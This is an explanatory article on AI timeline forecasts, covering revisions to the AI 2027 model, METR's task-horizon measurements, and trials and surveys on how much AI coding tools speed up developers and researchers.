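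With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth moved the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. This five-year shift is as large as the whole revision from the old model to the new one. Combining exponential growth with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

Titotal also ran the April model backwards to test whether it could reproduce the past (backcasting), and it did badly. The speed-up fell below 1x in earlier years, which would mean AI tools had slowed research down, and the superexponential curve did not match the older time horizons. AI Futures accepted this and attributed most of it to the interpolation bug. Fixing the bug made the superexponential curve fit the older measurements much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. AI Futures said the good fit was partly luck, because it had not run the test before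 publishing.

The corrected model's estimates of the research speed-up also looked reasonable, but the comparison was weak. There were no measurements of how much AI had sped up research in the past, so the project used the combined guesses of six people connected with it: Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three of the project's research scholars. Agreement with those guesses shows that the model was consistent with its authors' beliefs, but not whether those beliefs were right.

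Titotal also pointed out that the project had publicised the scenario with a graph of rising time horizons whose curve did not come from the model. The authors agreed that they should have used a real model run or labelled the graph more clearly. They later found that the curve had a bug of its own. They denied that the curve had exaggerated their case, because it rose faster during 2025 than the model's typical path, so new AI systems would have looked further ahead of expectations if people had compared them with the model.

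Titotal also criticised the project's second April model, which first forecast when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and then added time for the gaps between such tasks and real work. Titotal saw no purpose in the RE-Bench step, and the authors basically agreed and dropped it from the December model.

After the authors addressed the points raised by titotal and Johnson, and a few smaller ones of their own, the time-horizon model's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The delay in the median was a little under half of the five-year shift, and it came from correcting the old model before the new one replaced it.

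The authors denied that errors of this size made the model worthless. They said that mistakes were normal in a young field, and that the alternative to an imperfect model was intuition alone. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The degree costs a lot up front and pays off over decades, so anyone who ignores AI forecasts when choosing is in effect betting that AGI is far away.

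The example shows why people need some forecast, but it is a weaker defence of this particular one, since a model with a large error can mislead someone who would otherwise have stayed uncertain. Lifland's practice was better than his argument, because he had distrusted the April model enough to give a later date than the model's, and his date held up better.

### Whether the new model answers the critique

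The December model fixes the errors that titotal identified. It handles diminishing returns properly and no longer needs the faulty interpolation. Its simulation begins in 2012, so anyone can compare its early results with what actually happened. A website lets visitors change the settings.

The revised model has been only partly validated. AI Futures used backcasts of the research speed-up to choose the model's structure and settings, so a good fit to the past can't count as an independent test. It acknowledged that only some of the settings were based on data and the rest were intuitive guesses. Titotal, after a quick look, wanted to see some attempt to validate the model against real data, and remarked that METR's plain exponential trend had held up well for nearly a year.

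The METR researcher also questioned using time horizons at all, because it is unclear what a task lasting several years would be or how a given horizon translates into faster research. One of the authors replied that the model used time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The authors had wanted to include other ways of estimating this but ran out of time. Kokotajlo was also nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend. He would have preferred to extrapolate measured coding speed-ups, if anyone had collected good measurements every six months.

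Titotal had also complained that the April model was too complicated for so little data, but the new model was more complicated still. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters in the new model and offered a version with eight. Under deliberately conservative assumptions, and with computing power and algorithms improving at current rates, the simpler version's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development was late 2032.

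This is some evidence that the December dates don't depend on the AI Futures model's extra complexity. The evidence isn't independent, though, because METR based the simpler version on that model and kept its basic assumptions about how research works.

The critique was therefore right about the April model's errors and that nobody had shown the model could predict anything. The December model is more believable because it no longer contains assumptions that AI Futures rejects. When AI Futures published it, nobody knew whether it would forecast better.

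### Adjustments by judgement

Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo adopted the new model's dates unchanged. Lifland's own forecast for the automated coder was mid-2032, again later than his model's. He allowed less for undiscovered mistakes than he had in April because the project had tested the new model much more thoroughly.

Lifland also worried about the model's assumption that training data improves in step with algorithms. He guessed that treating data separately would push the forecast for the automated coder slightly later, at least if companies could not rely fully on synthetic data, which AI systems generate. His final forecast gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by the middle of 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

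To be cautious, Kokotajlo added a year to the dates from his own version of the model, moving the automated coder from 2029 to 2030 and the superhuman AI researcher from 2030 to 2031. He also widened the range in both directions and left a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

He did this against his instincts. Looking at five years of progress, and especially at the past year of coding agents, he felt that "we just aren't more than 5 years away from the AC milestone". AI Futures Project wrote that he took such feelings seriously because they had served him well before, notably in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario he had based almost entirely on intuition. The forecast's median of 2030 is consistent with that feeling, since it is within about five years of December 2025, but the forecast also gives roughly even odds that the milestone will take longer.

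Extrapolating AI revenue, a much cruder method, also gave a date in the early 2030s. The leading AI companies' revenue was about 20 billion dollars a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach 100 trillion dollars, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo trusted this method less than the model but gave it some weight.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the new model, moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount.

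## What task-horizon measurements showed

AI Futures based its forecasts of coding automation largely on the growth of AI's time horizon, which Kokotajlo thought was the best single source of evidence, though a limited one. In 2025, horizons grew faster than in earlier years, but on some comparisons they fell well behind what AI 2027 depicted.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

To measure an AI's horizon, METR first has to know how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Each task is self-contained, and software can score the result. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and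 another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Staff review suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of any length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

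Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%. It equals h/4^(1/k), so a flatter curve (a smaller k) puts the two horizons further apart.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task.

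The people METR times also start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

### The 2025 results

The table gives horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets. METR (2026) published both sets of 50% figures when it released version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026. The 80% figures come from the original suite. tdo (2025) gives those for o3 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, which summarizes METR's GPT-5 report.

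| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | 80% horizon, original suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February) | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | 15 |
| o3 (April) | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 20 |
| GPT-5 (August) | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | 173 (81–411) | none given | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | 27 |

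In its first report on Codex-Max, METR had put the 50% horizon slightly lower, at 162 minutes (75 to 350), and called the improvement on-trend.

In the nine months from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the original suite grew fivefold, doubling about every four months. The 80% horizon less than doubled. Codex-Max did better at 80%, but its horizon was still little more than double the February level. The April model started with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which would have put the 80% horizon at an hour or more by the end of the nine months.

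Opus 4.5 looked fast on one measure and slow on the other because its curve was unusually flat. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, while for Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly eleven. Putting the published horizons into the formula gives these approximate success rates:

| Time a person needs | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
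| 2 hours | 53% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 27% | 43% |

The two models were about equally reliable on short tasks, but Opus 4.5 was more reliable on long ones. Performance on long tasks affects the 50% horizon much more than the 80% horizon.

The method can even give an improved model a lower 80% horizon than its predecessor. Suppose a suite contains only 15-minute and eight-hour tasks. Both models succeed at 78% of the short tasks, but the old model succeeds at 10% of the long ones and the new model at 40%. The fitted curve gives the old model a 50% horizon of 53 minutes and the new one 207 minutes. But the 80% horizon falls from 13 minutes to 12, because the better results on long tasks flatten the whole curve. Kokotajlo complained about this property in the AI Futures Project's December post, although he guessed that it made little difference in practice.

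The 80% figures were weaker evidence of a slowdown than they looked, because they don't capture most of what Opus 4.5 added. They do show that AI's reliability on short tasks improved slowly, which matters to a company that wants to hand over its coding without checking every result.

The 50% figures had a different weakness, a shortage of long tasks. The original suite had only 14 tasks that took people eight hours or more, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to 21 hours. Version 1.1 had 31 such tasks and brought the interval's upper end down to about 12 hours. But people had completed timed runs of only five of the 31, and METR relied on estimates for the other 26.

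### Faster than before, slower than the scenario

Ryan Greenblatt, whose timelines Kokotajlo broadly shared in August 2025, had expected very fast AI progress that year. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that AI might have reached a 50% horizon of eight hours by then if companies had scaled up reinforcement learning and got their largest training runs to work well. GPT-5's 50% horizon was a little over two hours.

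Greenblatt calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress on this measure was around 50% faster than the long-run average, but he still lengthened his timelines because he had thought much faster progress was plausible and it had not happened. The data also seemed consistent with a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth close to the old rate. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

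AI Futures could describe progress as slower in a year of unusually fast growth because it was comparing that progress with the scenario, which required the trend to accelerate. The April model's first doubling took 4.5 months (137 days), almost exactly the rate Greenblatt measured, though he measured it at 50% reliability and the model used 80%. Each later doubling had to be shorter than the last, and AI's help with research had to shorten them further.

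The graph that AI Futures had used to publicise the scenario set an even higher standard, with a curve that put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. Getting there from 15 minutes takes four doublings in about ten months, or one every two and a half months. When GPT-5's horizon was measured at 25 minutes in August, a reader replying to tdo called this strong evidence against the superexponential model and could not see how any company would release an AI with eight times that horizon before the end of the year. The reader was right about the curve, but a bug had made the curve misrepresent the superexponential model.

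AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the measured 80% horizons with both lines. The horizons had moved at 0.66x the pace of the misdrawn curve, so AI took a year to cover what the curve covered in eight months. They had moved at 1.04x the pace of a trajectory from the April model itself. The project chose a central trajectory from the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does. If the project had made its April predictions with the new model, the result would have fallen between 0.66x and 1.04x.

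This is in tension with the December post, which attributed 0.6 years of delay to slow growth in 80% horizons. The two comparisons don't necessarily contradict each other, because they used different reference trajectories and the later one adjusted for version 1.1 of METR's suite. But the delay can disappear when the reference trajectory and task set change, so it is weak evidence that AI had slowed down. Unless one uses the faulty curve, time horizons contributed little to the project's overall finding that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

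By the end of the year, Greenblatt's estimate also looked too slow. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the 2025 doubling time at roughly three and a half months and wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had been significantly better than he expected. In August, when Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029, he had broadly agreed with a reading of the trend that a few more models later overturned.

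### Extending the trend to full automation

An extrapolation shows how much the doubling time matters. Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes in November 2025. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 3,750-fold, which takes 11.9 doublings. If it needs three working years, the horizon must double 13.5 times.

On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line, while superexponential growth bends upwards and eventually becomes vertical. The last column uses Lifland's December setting, in which each doubling takes 8% less time than the previous one.

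| First doubling | Requirement | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 year | November 2029 | July 2028 |
| 4 months | 3 years | May 2030 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | 1 year | October 2032 | June 2030 |
| 7 months | 3 years | September 2033 | October 2030 |

These dates don't account for AI's help with research, which would make them earlier, or slower growth in computing power, which would make them later. Tripling the required horizon delays the dates by two to eleven months. Assuming the horizon doubles every seven months instead of every four delays them by two to three and a half years, so whether the fast trend of 2024 and 2025 lasts matters far more than how long a horizon a coder needs.

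The choice between exponential and superexponential growth matters nearly as much, but measurements can't yet distinguish the two. After four doublings, the two four-month curves are less than two months apart. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5, even in version 1.1, spans more than two doublings, or about eight months of progress.

METR uses an exponential for task horizons because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Greenblatt also thought a plain exponential fitted well. He accepted that superexponential growth would matter eventually, but expected little effect before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He reasoned that people use the same skills for tasks lasting a few months as for tasks lasting years, whereas the skills for a day's or a week's work are not enough for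 either. He also guessed that AI would develop such general skills later than people do.

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagreed about how fast task horizons would grow. Greenblatt expected them to double about every 170 days over the following two years. He gave a 10–15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast on average before horizons reached one month, and he thought Kokotajlo's figure was closer to 35%. He also expected a long wait after that, with a median of perhaps two years between one-month benchmark tasks and full automation of research engineering. Someone can therefore share Kokotajlo's reading of the METR data and still forecast a later date.

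### Why Kokotajlo expected the fast trend to fade

In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it plausible but unlikely that the recent speed-up in task horizons was the beginning of superexponential growth, which could make horizons shoot up within a year or two. He gave two reasons in the AI Futures Project's post. Other benchmarks had sped up as well, and nobody had a theory for why progress on those should be superexponential. A simpler explanation for the speed-up was that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) since 2024.

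The RL explanation implies that the faster horizon growth is temporary. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training computation for RL. It can raise this to 50% by taking computation from other training, so RL grows fiftyfold without any increase in the total. Moving the other half to RL would only double it. After that, RL can grow only as fast as total training computation, which grows much more slowly. Kokotajlo expected horizon growth to fall back towards its long-run average once RL made up most of training, and he thought this might be starting "about now".

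*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, made much the same argument. It estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

The timing supports the first half of the explanation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that several measures of capability accelerated around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. Companies train these models heavily with RL. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is hard to check, since programming and mathematics are natural targets for RL.

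The second half of the prediction, that the boost would soon run out, has not come true so far. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR's updated chart still had horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, the same tenfold increase a year. Kokotajlo had called a slowdown more likely than not "in the next year or two", so his prediction has another year to come true. But a forecast that assumed an immediate slowdown would already be off by several months.

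### Doubts about the measure

Kokotajlo worried about relying on METR's trend partly because of how METR produces it. As he understood it, the people timed on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those timed on the shorter ones. A long task that takes an excellent engineer eight hours might take an average one 16, but an AI that can do it gets credit for eight. If he was right, horizons measured against people of constant skill would have grown faster than METR's figures.

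Nobody outside METR has been able to check this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, asked METR for the data and named only one bias that might alter the doubling time, which was that more skilled people may have been timed on the harder tasks. The other problems in the re-analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10% but had a much larger effect on the horizons themselves. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

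An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the trend that forecasters extend. It does change the date when AI is predicted to reach a specific horizon, such as one year. If all the figures are off by a factor of 2.3, that date moves by about five months at the current pace.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raised a more basic problem with the curve. METR's fit assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian relaxed this assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

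Most of the 80% horizons of 2025 fell inside the flat range, between 15 and 30 minutes. In that range, a small change in ability or in the choice of tasks can change a horizon a lot. This is another reason not to read much into the difference between 27 and 32 minutes, or into a single year's growth in the 80% horizon.

METR found a similar sensitivity when it moved to version 1.1. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89, without any new model releases. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its original estimates for the oldest models. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

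Kokotajlo's last worry was cost. Each time horizons double, METR has to write tasks that are twice as long and pay people for twice as many hours to complete each one. He feared that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, just when forecasters would most need to know whether horizons were growing steadily or accelerating towards infinity.

### The April 2026 revision

The December forecast was out of date within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar case. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra did not take the exact number literally, but she thought her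 forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

AI Futures drew the same conclusion in April. It switched to version 1.1 of METR's suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland then shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, and Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The AI Futures Project's update gives these changes:

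| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time, Kokotajlo | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Current doubling time, Lifland | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Horizon needed for an automated coder, Kokotajlo | 3 years | 1 year |
| Median for an automated coder, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Median for an automated coder, Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

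The shorter doubling time probably accounts for most of the shift in Kokotajlo's median, although the lower requirement is the more striking change. In the superexponential calculation above, shortening the first doubling from 5.5 months to four brings a three-year horizon forward by about 13 months. Reducing the requirement to one year then saves only two more months. The total of 15 months is close to the shift in his median.

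The new doubling time came partly from better measurement of old models and partly from new models that kept to the fast trend. Only the new models are evidence about what happened after December. The authors wrote that progress in agentic coding had been "faster than we expected over the last 3-5 months". They also cited the rapid growth in the use of coding agents, and that some company researchers they respected still expected automated research sooner than they did, though they gave this less weight.

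The trend in time horizons was a minor reason for the December revision to later dates, but the main reason for the April revision to earlier ones. If Kokotajlo had expected in December that the recent pace of growth would continue rather than slow, much of the April revision would have been unnecessary.

### Longer tasks and the limits of the method

By early 2026, few of the tasks used to measure time horizons were still too hard for the best models. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. It needed new tasks to keep up with the models. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite.

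METR published a larger update on 20 November. Its title describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as growing fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old one. Faisal reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, it is about eight times that of Opus 4.5 a year earlier, which is what three doublings at the fast rate would produce.

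The update also tested models on work that software cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation takes some of the research taste that AI needs after it has automated coding, so a horizon of a week on checkable tasks is little evidence of how close AI is to having that taste.

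Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap in ordinary company work. In that comparison, AI 2027's projected 80% horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as the tasks that AI handles inside OpenAI and Google. Part of the difference must come from the tasks, since real projects are messier than METR's tasks and depend on knowledge that a newcomer lacks. But AI Futures can't dismiss the comparison for that reason, because it was forecasting the automation of real projects.

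AI 2027 set a demanding target for the end of 2026, even on METR's kind of task. According to the AI Futures Project, the central trajectory, which measured horizons slightly outpaced in 2025, reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by then, and a version made with the newer model reaches about a year. In 2025, the 80% horizons in the table above were between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizons. If that is still roughly true, models that can do a week's work half the time are well short of both targets.

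## What trials and surveys of coding agents showed

The biggest change in the December 2025 model was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. This change accounted for two of the model's five years of delay. Time horizons don't measure that speed-up. An AI that can do a two-hour task may still save an engineer very little time, because the engineer has to explain the task, wait for the result and correct it. Measuring the time saved requires comparing work done with AI to similar work done without it, as METR did in an experiment between February and June 2025.

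### METR's randomized trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and contributed 1,500 changes. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting new work.

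Each developer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that job. The developers had defined the jobs before the coin flip, so AI couldn't make them look more productive just by writing longer code or breaking the work into smaller pieces.

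When the coin flip came up for AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which nobody had expected. The right-hand column of the table shows each change in time as a speed-up, so values below 1x are slowdowns.

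| | Time per task with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter | 1.64x |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% longer | 0.84x |

The developers judged reasonably well which tasks would take longest, with forecasts that correlated with actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and their view hardly changed after weeks of using it.

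Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex, AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount to the rest, which counts against inexperience with AI tools as an explanation. But the study had only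 16 developers, so comparisons between subgroups are only suggestive.

### Engineers at AI companies

The trial is weak evidence about engineers at leading AI companies, whose speed matters most to AI 2027. Like the trial's developers, they work in large codebases where much knowledge is unwritten. But they write many scripts for a single experiment, and they get new models early. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising too far, and thought AI might well speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code.

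Anthropic (2025) made a similar argument in a study of its own staff. Its engineers said they gave Claude work that was easy to check, dull or disposable, and kept work that depended on context or design judgement. The company said the tasks the engineers kept closely resembled those on which METR had found AI unhelpful, and suggested that its staff had learned to delegate well.

This is plausible, but the developers in METR's trial could also skip AI whenever they expected it to be useless. Among the tasks where METR allowed AI and checked the recordings, they used it on about five out of six. Being free to choose when to use AI doesn't help people who misjudge where it saves time, and Anthropic had no measurements showing that its staff judged better.

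The trial also tested tools that soon became outdated. In preliminary tests, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for these same projects, but it left out documentation and tests or broke style rules. Modest improvements in AI could remove a good part of the work of fixing these problems.

### How the trial lengthened the forecasts

METR published the result in July 2025. Lifland cited this "downlift" that month when he moved his AGI median to 2033, but he didn't say how much of the move came from the trial and how much from corrections to the April model.

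After the trial, AI Futures also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025. It said that by the end of the year, the estimate had risen only to about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. This was the main reason the research speed-up scored badly when the project compared 2025 with AI 2027.

A lower starting point delays every later milestone, even if AI improves as fast as expected. Suppose a forecaster thought AI made research 10% faster in early 2025, but the true figure was 5%, and that this speedup doubles every five months. AI then reaches 10%, 20% and every later level up to the automated coder five months later than forecast. So this part of the revision mostly corrected the estimate of where AI stood in early 2025, and little of it, if any, came from new evidence about how fast AI had improved since.

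AI Futures didn't apply the 0.84x figure directly to AI companies, which would have been a mistake. The trial mattered more because it showed how wrong programmers' self-reports could be. Estimates of the speed-up had relied heavily on such reports, and the programmers in the trial were off by about 40 percentage points, believing AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### METR's second experiment

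METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more varied projects. METR (2026) published results for more than 800 tasks in February:

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
| New (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

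Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect. The interval for the returning developers also slightly overlaps with the one from the first trial, so the apparent change from slowdown to speed-up is uncertain too. METR still thought AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, based mainly on conversations with participants.

METR thought the true speed-up was probably higher than its figures because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR made this problem worse by cutting the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

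Holding back a single task like that can hide the whole effect. A developer might have nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speed-up of 1.9x. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the measured speed-up is 1x.

Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took. Others abandoned tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

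*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, estimates a 6% speed-up for the whole sample, and between 5% and 25% depending on the tasks and developers. One calculation, which uses deliberately generous values for the missing tasks and people, gives about 20%. That is still far below the speed-ups people reported for themselves, though any estimate of the effect on work that nobody submitted is a guess.

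### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic publishes a system card describing its tests of each new model, and several of these cards include a poll of technical staff about how much more productive AI makes them. In November 2025, Anthropic asked 18 people, most of them among its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code (its coding agent), to spend more than two hours trying Claude Opus 4.5 on their own work. For Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic deliberately included people who were not power users. The April figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic compared working with the model to working without any AI.

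| Poll | Who answered | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | average 1.5x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | a small group of staff | 1.2x to 1.4x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 people, mostly heavy users | median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 people in varied roles | median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 130 people | geometric mean about 4x |

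The answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3x to 8x, and a few high ones raise an ordinary average well above the median. A geometric mean, which averages the answers by multiplying rather than adding them, reduces this effect.

The polls aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic changed who it asked and which average it reported. The median stayed at 2x from November to February, which could mean that AI helped no more than before, or that ordinary users got as much help from Opus 4.6 as enthusiasts had got from Opus 4.5.

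None of these figures can be inferred from how much code AI writes. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt noted that Claude probably wrote most of the code Anthropic's staff committed in late 2025, when they reported a speed-up of only 20–40%. Engineers still have to specify, read and fix the code that AI writes.

### Why trials and self-reports disagree

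Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their work three times faster. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their output had become, and the medians were between 1.4x and 2x.

The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website, which would have taken 30 times as long without it. The rest of the week's work goes at normal speed. Doing all the same work without AI would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic can truthfully report a 3.9x speed-up. But the academic would never have built the website without AI, and it may be worth very little.

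In August 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work otherwise, including dashboards and small repairs that no one had considered worth the time. METR suspected that people answering Anthropic's polls were imagining doing their current tasks without AI, which would inflate the figures.

But that can't explain the gap in METR's first trial, where the tasks were the same in both conditions and the developers still believed they had been faster. They misjudged the effect, possibly because some of them found working with AI less tiring. METR knows of no other study that has both measured a speed-up and asked the same people to estimate it, so it is unknown how much people overestimate the effect of newer tools.

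METR found some signs that its survey respondents were overestimating too. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Trials and surveys also attract different people. METR's second experiment lost the people who relied most on AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The trials therefore probably understate the effect of AI, and the surveys probably overstate it. For AI company engineers in the spring of 2026, a plausible range for the effect is from a little over 1x to a little under 4x.

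### Why doubling coding speed doesn't double research speed

A coding speed-up makes researchers faster only during the part of their work that is coding. If c is the share of their time that coding takes up without AI, and s is the coding speed-up, then

speed-up in labour = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ s)

Suppose coding takes up half of a 10-hour job and AI doubles the speed of coding. The coding then takes 2.5 hours instead of 5, and everything else still takes 5. The whole job takes 7.5 hours, so the work goes 1.33 times as fast.

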